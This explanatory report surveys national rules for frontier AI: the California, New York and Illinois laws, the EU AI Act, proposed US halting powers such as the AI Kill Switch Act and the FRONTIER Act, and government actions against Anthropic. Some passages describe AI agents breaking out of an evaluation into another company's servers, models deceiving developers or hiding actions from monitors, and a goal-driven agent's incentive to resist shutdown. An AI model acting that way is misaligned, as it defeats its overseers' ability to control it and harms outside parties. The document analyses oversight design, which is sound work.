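# Tradeoffs in designing national rules for frontier AI

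## What do people want from national rules on frontier AI, and when do those aims conflict?

National rules for frontier AI are the laws, official practices and formal promises a country uses to oversee the companies that build its most capable general-purpose AI models. Most are recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California enacted the first American state law on catastrophic AI risk in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws with largely the same text. The United States Congress has not passed a comprehensive law.

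Pressure for stricter rules rose in 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that over the summer AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that in September the heads of several leading developers called for a slower pace. People who agree that governments should act still disagree about what they should do. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 at which a Utah legislator, the head of a technology trade group and a privacy advocate all wanted more oversight of AI but disagreed about which government should provide it. Part of the trouble is that most people want several things from the rules, and some of those aims conflict.

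### Frontier models, regimes and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the most capable "foundation models", which take a great deal of data and computing power to build and can serve many different uses. The definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper, also requires that the model could have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety.

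A company can't tell in advance from either definition whether the law covers it, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Legislators therefore use proxies that a company can calculate. California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The model's developer counts as "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year.

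A country's regime is the combination of laws, agencies, courts, auditors and voluntary agreements it uses to oversee frontier AI models. A country can have a regime without a frontier AI statute.

The American state laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere. The thresholds were negotiated. An earlier draft,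 which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, put the threshold at more than 100 people.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than this definition might suggest. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which in most cases means that someone has already died or been injured. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an agent breaks into another company's servers but injures nobody, the developer may not have to report it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that advocates of tighter rules want the reporting threshold lowered for that reason. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control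 incidents".

### What binds developers now

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market and puts heavier duties on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. A Code of Practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show equivalent compliance by other means. Signatories commit to adopting a safety framework before release and to reporting incidents by set deadlines, the shortest of which is two days, for the worst disruptions of critical infrastructure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require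 a provider to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

At the federal level in the United States, developers' commitments are mostly voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that commits the companies to safety policies, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Deadlines set in early December call for an internal safety team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and for minimum internal standards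 and a first meeting of a board committee by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Missing a deadline would not break any law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would allow the federal government to suspend development. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill's Democratic sponsor is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, with Democrats about to control both chambers.

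The binding American laws on frontier AI are those of California, New York and Illinois, which share one core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it lacked specificity, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois then became the first state to require a yearly outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts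 AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the main differences, using the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
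| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

China's Interim Measures of August 2023 require providers to register a model and pass a security assessment before release if their public-facing service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values and avoids discrimination. Zhang and colleagues judge that these rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. For catastrophic risk, China has so far relied on guidance and pledges, such as the safety commitments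 that 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed in December 2024.

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests these models with the developers' consent, and existing regulators apply general law to uses of AI in their sectors.

### Twelve criteria

*Frontier AI Regulation* proposed three building blocks in 2023: standards for developers, visibility for regulators, and some means of securing compliance. Much of the later argument is about their side effects, namely what an agency might do with its power, who might get hold of its files, and how soon its rules will be out of date. Twelve criteria cover most of what people ask for.

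- Power to halt: legal authority to order a developer to restrict, suspend or stop the training, internal use or release of a model. People want it because release is hard to undo. Once a model is out, misuse is difficult to prevent and its capabilities are difficult to contain.
- Protection from state abuse: limits that keep officials from using regulatory power for ends other than safety, such as punishing critics, favouring allies or gaining control of the technology. An official who can stop a model can also threaten to.
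- Protection from capture: safeguards against a regulator's coming to serve the firms it regulates. The risk is obvious in a field where the firms employ most of the experts. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme, which spares taxpayers and gives the agency a reason to keep its payers content.
- Government access to information: officials' ability to learn what developers know about their models. Most evidence of danger sits inside the companies, including evidence about models that the public never sees.
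- Security against leaks: protection of that information from thieves, spies and careless handling. The files may hold trade secrets or describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. California's legislature exempted incident reports from public-records requests on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety.
- Public accountability: enough openness for voters, journalists and legislators to judge both the developer and the agency.
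- Candid reporting: developers' willingness to tell the government promptly about safety incidents, in which a model caused or seriously risked harm, and about near misses, in which harm was possible but did not follow. Companies usually see the warning signs first.
- Enforcement: the ability to detect a breach and to make it costly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains that California must rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and the law firm Akerman likewise finds no clear mechanism for verifying compliance in California or New York. The Californian maximum of $1 million is also at most a fifth of one per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue.
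- Uniformity: one set of definitions and duties across the country. Matt Schruers, the trade-group head on the December panel, argued that inconsistent state rules weigh most on smaller businesses and could drive some services out of some states.
- Room for experiment: freedom for different governments to try different rules. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose results Congress can build on.
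- Adaptability: the means to change the rules as the technology changes. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace a threshold's metric altogether as well as adjust its value. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, though it can only recommend a change.
- Durability: the power of rules to survive a change of government or a loss of public interest. President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with foundation models, lasted until his successor rescinded it.

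Bommasani and colleagues call their broader principles a package and say that they are "not mutually exclusive". That is easy to accept of general principles, since everyone can favour both transparency and security. It is harder to accept when a legislature has to decide who reads a report, how quickly, and what happens to the company that sent it.

### Three kinds of conflict

Some aims contradict each other by definition. States cannot all have the same rule and also experiment with different ones. Illinois will soon require outside audits while California does not, so comparing the two may show within a few years whether audits catch anything. A single national audit rule that overrode state law would end that comparison. A country can at most divide the subjects between the federal government and the states, which leaves the contradiction in place within each subject. Fiefia, for example,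 proposed that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that the states keep matters such as deepfakes and children's safety.

Other aims are compatible in principle but compete for the same staff or time. In New York, a single office will review incident reports, receive summaries of internal risk and recommend updates to the law. A specialist who is investigating a company's report for enforcement has less time to work out whether 10^26 operations is still the right threshold, which would help keep the law adaptable. More funding eases this kind of conflict, but slowly when skilled people are scarce. An earlier draft of SB 53 required outside audits but delayed them until 2030 so that the small AI auditing industry could grow. The final law has no audit requirement.

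The third kind of conflict arises only when rules are designed in a particular way, as with enforcement and candid reporting in California. The state can fine a large developer for failing to report an incident, which encourages reports. But it can also fine the developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, and an honest incident report may be the best evidence of that failure. The statute offers no lower penalty to a company that comes forward, so a company unsure whether an event counts as a critical safety incident has some reason to decide that it does not. The EU code partly addresses this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. A legislature could go further and grant a safe harbour, a promise of reduced or no penalty for a firm that reports promptly. Enforcement and candid reporting do not inherently conflict, though it would take evidence to know whether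 companies respond to these incentives as predicted.

These kinds of dispute need different remedies. Resolving a contradiction means choosing between aims, while a shortage can be addressed with money and training, and a bad design can be replaced with a better one. People who mistake a bad design for a contradiction will give up an aim unnecessarily.

### The Pareto frontier

Economists use the Pareto frontier to tell a real trade-off from a wasteful design. Let s_i(x) be the score of design x on criterion i. Design x dominates design y if s_i(x) ≥ s_i(y) on every criterion and s_i(x) > s_i(y) on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of designs that no other design dominates. No change to a design on the frontier can improve one criterion without making another worse.

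This simplified example compares four ways a government could learn about a developer's internal safety tests. Each has an invented score out of ten on two criteria.

| Design | Government access to information | Security against leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer emails full results and the agency stores copies | 9 | 3 |
| Developer emails summaries | 4 | 5 |
| Developer sends summaries through a restricted channel | 4 | 7 |
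| Officials read full results on the developer's premises and take no copies | 8 | 7 |

The restricted channel, which resembles California's arrangement, is better than emailed summaries because it gives officials the same information more safely. Reading on the premises is better still, because it is equally secure and far more informative. Illinois would let developers impose conditions of this sort on their auditors, including on-site review and limits on taking notes. That leaves a trade-off between reading on the premises and emailing everything. Officials with their own copies can rerun an analysis or compare companies' results, but the copies can be stolen.

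The example also shows that a frontier depends on which designs people have thought of. Without the last row of the table, the restricted channel would be on the frontier, and a legislator could reasonably believe that more information must mean less security. Testing whether two aims conflict therefore means searching for a design that improves one without worsening the other. This doesn't require agreement about how much each aim is worth, or exact scores, as long as the scores are in the right order.

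This comparison can miss a design's drawbacks, because a design can do well on the two criteria in the table by doing worse on a third that the table omits. Reading on the premises takes officials' time, which an agency with few specialists may not have, so adding a column for enforcement might return the restricted channel to the frontier. Each added criterion tends to keep more designs on the frontier, because a design stays there if it beats every rival on even one criterion. With twelve criteria the frontier can include a great many designs, and choosing among whole regimes then requires judging which aims matter most.

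## Who could order a frontier model stopped, and under what rules?

In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how legal systems interrupt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) found that no American legal instrument written for AI lets anyone halt a system in operation. State statutes require reports and disclosures. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI expressly does not authorise compulsory approval of new models. When the Commerce Department acted against two Anthropic models that month, it relied on export controls.

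Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the authority to have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Several proposals in Washington would create an American equivalent, and they differ on almost every detail.

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would let a federal official order a frontier model stopped. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a model. It is in the Homeland Security Committee, and its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a broader power to the Secretary of Commerce. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version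 on 19 November but no new bill text, so the comparison here uses the July text.

In October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported a third design, a draft bill from Anthropic that would let only a federal judge order a halt. Senate negotiators had discussed a role for the courts a month earlier, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

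Two newer proposals are harder to compare with the bills. The SAFE AI Act, announced on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), is an outline with no statutory wording. California's November report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* describes an order that would take effect immediately, pending review.

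Some proposals do not use halting orders. Under the blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published in June, a government evaluator could not block a release, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). At the other extreme, bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause the development of advanced systems by statute until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would not require a finding about any particular model.

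### The parts of a halting power

A law that allows a frontier model to be stopped must specify who decides, what triggers the decision and how much evidence is required. The order must also cover the dangerous activity, which may be training or internal use as well as release. Legislators can require milder measures first, limit how long the order lasts and provide for review. They can also specify how a model returns to service, which is the provision they most often leave out.

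| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | European Commission |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
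| Evidence | Secretary's determination | Preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | Commerce's case to the judge | For mitigation measures, an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern |
| Reach | Models offered to outside users | Development, release and internal use | Release or use | Models on the EU market |
| Milder measures | Order must be proportionate | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless too urgent; partial restrictions | None reported | Optional dialogue; provider may offer commitments |
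| Time limit | None | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None reported | None |
| Review | Secretary reconsiders on request; appeals court | Department hearing; district court once the order is final | Judge decides before the halt | EU courts, after the decision |
| Return to service | No rule | Order states the conditions; Secretary must lift it when the developer meets them | None reported | No rule |
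| Highest penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; prison for wilful violations | None reported | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What can set off an order

The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a model stopped only after certain events had occurred. The department could act, even if no harm had resulted, when a model had interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealed its capabilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursued a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. It could also act if a model's unintended conduct had caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

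Under the FRONTIER Act, an order to stop a model requires the Secretary of Commerce to find that its development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Act uses the same casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophe as the state laws.

The two bills would therefore cover different dangers. If testers found before release that a model reliably helps with making a pathogen, Commerce could halt it under the FRONTIER Act, but Homeland Security could not use the AI Kill Switch Act, because nothing would have happened yet and no outsider would have access. If a widely used model hid a harmless action from its monitor, Homeland Security could act that day, whereas Commerce would first have to conclude that the episode indicated a risk of mass casualties.

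The FRONTIER Act defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. Read literally, this covers a present risk even if the harm could be months away. A developer would presumably argue that "imminent" must mean more than this, and a court would have to settle the point.

*Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the bill would let officials see a lot but act only on large events. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a loss of control, or a model's deception of its developer, even without evidence of harm, but none of these would justify an order by itself. The critique is right that orders are reserved for large events, but officials would not have to wait for one to occur. They could treat a theft or loss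 of control as evidence that one is coming.

Anthropic's draft uses the same casualty and damage figures but covers fewer causes. According to CNA, the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's evasion of its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act covers roughly the same causes as the state laws, including chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

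### Who judges the evidence

The AI Kill Switch Act sets few formal requirements for issuing an order. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, must determine that an incident occurred. The bill sets no standard of proof and requires no published reasons, though the Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so the agency might hear of it from the victim first.

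The FRONTIER Act requires more evidence for an order over time. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. A final order needs a written finding that gives the facts and main reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, it must apply those methods and attach the result. At a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it.

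Some of that evidence would come from independent evaluators. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to retain a licensed verification organisation with continuous access to their records, and an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Anthropic's draft contains a similar duty, with the 72 hours running from the end of the evaluator's assessment.

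The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary must consult but may overrule. The Secretary doesn't have to act on a referral either. The bill provides that the Secretary "may" issue an order and "shall" lift one when its conditions are met. Homeland Security's power is also optional, so these bills allow officials to stop a model but don't require anyone to do so.

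That gap can matter even with a simple machine. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone could have used. He died ten days later. An official who can stop a model used by millions has stronger reasons to hesitate than those riders had, including the harm a mistaken shutdown could cause.

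### Whether an order reaches training and internal use

A model can be dangerous before anybody outside the company uses it. Thieves can steal its weights, and its developer may run it as an agent with access to sensitive systems. A power to block only a model's release would not address these dangers.

The FRONTIER Act reaches the furthest. An order could cover all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use, and could apply only to particular people, purposes or means of access. Commerce could, for example, let a developer keep testing a model but forbid its use as an agent on the open internet. By default, an order would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could give a halted model a little extra training, rename it and carry on.

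The AI Kill Switch Act covers a company only if it offers a model to third parties and, together with its affiliates, earns at least $500 million a year from it. The actions the Act lists are to stop inference (running the model to answer requests), cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down, but it does not mention training.

The bill might not cover the incident that brought it publicity. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal evaluation, and one of the models was unreleased. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", which led Anadolu to conclude that the incident would not necessarily have activated the law. Against this, the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and an agent on somebody else's servers has left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other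 structured testing", so a company could claim the exclusion for any breakout that began as a test. A drafter could close this gap by ending the exclusion when a model gets outside the test environment.

Article 93 concerns making a model available on the market, so it is poorly suited to stopping a training run or a model that a company keeps to itself.

### Milder measures and the cost of stopping

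Stopping a machine can be dangerous too. Perez contrasts an escalator, which is usually safe to stop, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, and a railway, where stopping one train affects the rest of the network. A widely used model has something in common with all three. Hospitals, banks or software companies may depend on it, and some of its agents may be halfway through a task.

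The AI Kill Switch Act sets out what it calls a graduated deployment-corrections framework. In writing the rules, Homeland Security must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable a single capability, suspend the model, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. An emergency order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill does not require officials to try milder measures first, which makes sense if a model is spreading across other companies' servers.

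The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to notify the developer, hear its response and allow it to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger is too close. In that case the Secretary must explain the decision in writing and promptly afterwards give the developer the same chance to respond and fix the problem. Europe's process is gentler. The Commission may open a "structured dialogue" before it requests a measure, and if the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

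### How long a halt lasts and how it ends

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed timetable. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, it binds the developer at once. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has thirty days from the request to decide. A developer that asks on 11 March might therefore get its answer on 10 April. The provisional order expires on 15 April, 45 days after service, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which could run for another 90 days, to 14 July. Each renewal can also last up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

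In this example, no court could consider an ordinary challenge until the Secretary issued a final order, up to 45 days into the halt. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, no court would review it, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A second provisional order against the same activity must rest on materially different facts. The federal district court in Washington can overturn a final order that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the court's review unless the court suspends it.

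This is later review, in which a court checks an order after it has taken effect, and the AI Kill Switch Act also uses it. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Anthropic's draft requires prior review, in which a court must approve a halt before it begins. The draft would also bar every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model.

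The FRONTIER Act also has an exclusivity clause. No federal official, including the President, could use any other legal route to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers only that ground, so it might not stop officials who relied on another reason.

The bills differ most on how a halt ends. An order under the FRONTIER Act must state the criteria for lifting it and, where a fix is possible, describe the fix. The developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. The AI Kill Switch Act has no time limit and no rule for resuming operation. A company that had repaired its model would have no test to meet and would depend on the Secretary of Homeland Security or a court to lift the order. The department could set criteria in its rules or in each order, but the bill doesn't require it to.

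### Perez's survey of existing law

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume. South Korea's law on intelligent information services, for example, provides for an emergency shutdown, but only when an agency requests one.

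The count of seven out of forty covers private and international instruments as well as national laws, and a company's own safety policy cannot bind it as a statute would. The count therefore shows how rarely AI rules of any kind include a binding stop. His criticism that the EU AI Act leaves open who may order a suspension rests mainly on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. For general-purpose models, Article 93 does name the decision-maker, but it leaves the conditions for resuming open.

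The pending American bills would fill some of the gaps he identifies, but no single bill would fill them all. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve the model's weights and operating records and to notify users. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers include no such duties, but they set out how a halt ends. A legislature could combine these provisions, since they don't conflict.

Perez also studied what happens in practice when AI causes harm. He had two language models from rival companies independently code about 1,400 cases from the public AI Incident Database, using a protocol he had fixed in advance. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases he analysed, nobody stopped the system.

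Cases where a stop was possible but absent were coded by what was missing. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly legal authority. Somebody had a practical means of intervening, but nobody had a clear right to use it. For vehicles, robots and systems that act on their own, it was mostly the technical ability to stop them. Stops were still more common for more autonomous systems.

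The method guards against the quirks of a single model and against adjusting the rules to suit the results. It cannot catch a mistake that both models make. Deciding whether somebody could have stopped a system also means making a judgement about events that didn't happen, often from a short description. The sample includes only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded. If a company quietly disables a faulty system before it hurts anyone, the case may never appear, so the true share of systems that somebody stops could be higher than 20 per cent.

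The difference between the two groups matters more for national rules on frontier models than the 80 per cent figure. Few of the recorded harms resemble a catastrophe, and many involve systems far less capable than a frontier model. But if the pattern holds for AI agents, giving an official more authority will not be enough, because the developer may be unable to comply with the order.

### Why an order needs a developer who can obey it

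A government that orders a model stopped relies on the company to carry out the order. If the company hasn't built the necessary controls, the order can fail or cut off more users than the government intended. The June order against Anthropic barred only foreign nationals, but the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and had to cut off everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

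In other cases nobody knows whom to order. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, a regulator would not have known which company to send an emergency order to.

The developer may also be unable to stop the model. If it has published the model's weights, other people can keep running their own copies after it shuts down its servers. An agent's work may be spread among cloud services, tools and customers' systems, so that stopping it in one place leaves it running elsewhere.

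Finally, an agent may work against the stop. Continuing to run is useful for most goals, so a system that pursues a goal single-mindedly has some reason to avoid a shutdown. Penalizing disobedience does not fully solve this. Suppose a designer sets a penalty P for ignoring a stop command, and finishing a task is worth R to the agent. If the agent can finish only by ignoring the command, obeying is the better choice for it only when P > R. For any finite P, there could be a task with a larger R. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of utility cannot express the rule that disobedience is never allowed. The designer instead has to rank the stop command above every other goal, and the surrounding infrastructure must still be able to handle the change to a safe state. These difficulties are a reason to put the means of stopping outside the model, in its permissions,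 accounts and computing power.

Requiring developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models addresses these failures before an emergency. The idea predates the current bills. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Perez found that no frontier developer's own safety framework provides for halting a running model.

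The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend accounts that pose a risk, and shut the model down. The duty would apply whether or not anything had gone wrong. Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million a day for neglecting it. A company at the bill's revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from AI, so building the controls would usually be cheaper than going without them. Small violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days.

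The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act does not require companies to build the controls they would need to obey an order to stop a model. It sets fines of up to $10 million for each day of a violation and prison terms of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully disobeys. These penalties can make a reluctant company comply, but a company that never built the controls would still be unable to carry out the order.

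The AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown duty has several weaknesses. The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown, and it orders an audit only after a company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order. Unless Homeland Security investigates earlier, the controls could first be tested in a real emergency. Binding rules are due within 90 days of enactment, but the department's voluntary technical standards are not due until 180 days, which leaves companies to build the controls before they see the guidance. Because the duty applies only to models offered to outsiders, a company could run thousands of agents on an unreleased model without having to show that it can stop them.

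Perez proposes a wider duty that covers every point at which someone could halt an agent, backed by emergency authority over the infrastructure that runs it. If a developer could not or would not stop its model, the government could order the provider of its computing power to do so. He also wants independent fallbacks in case the stop fails, including ways to contain harm already under way. His proposal would address more of the failures described above, but it would also give the government power over companies that serve many customers besides the AI developer. An order to a cloud provider could interrupt unrelated businesses unless the provider could isolate the dangerous model, so the provider would also need a tested shutdown capacity.

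## How have governments used, and misused, their power over AI developers?

In 2026 the United States government twice used laws written for other purposes against Anthropic, a frontier developer. In February and March it used procurement law to cut the company off from federal work. In June it used export controls to force two of the company's models offline.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

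American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet fight reliably without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The restrictions were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

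For the Pentagon, the issue was who decides how it uses AI. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government business, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply.

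Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. No American business had received the supply-chain label before, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

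Anthropic sued in California, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly in its favour. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. She also held that Hegseth's designation broke the procurement statute he relied on. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models, which the government later conceded was false. The government's remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin found this hard to reconcile with their conduct. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and his department kept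 negotiating for a contract afterwards.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. A military that loses confidence in a vendor has a good reason to stop buying from it, but that does not justify barring a contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

The government has done better in another court. Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a 2018 law that sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court declined to pause the designation, although it considered Anthropic's challenges "substantial", according to SupplyChainBrain. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth.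 They suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation. Lin's ruling does not decide that case, and NPR, in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, expected the government to fight the ruling.

California responded with its own purchasing power. Its *Executive Order N-5-26*, signed on 30 March, requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, state agencies will receive guidance on how to keep buying from that company. The order protects only the company's sales to California, and it may not apply to the designations that prompted it because it covers "new" ones.

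### The June directive

Relations had improved by the spring. In April Anthropic gave a small group of American firms access to Mythos, a model that can find unknown software flaws and chain them into working attacks, so that the firms could repair their systems first. It consulted the government as the group grew. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations, but Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise. The White House says it first threatened export controls at that point. A source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the company cut off the Korean firm's access without any such threat.

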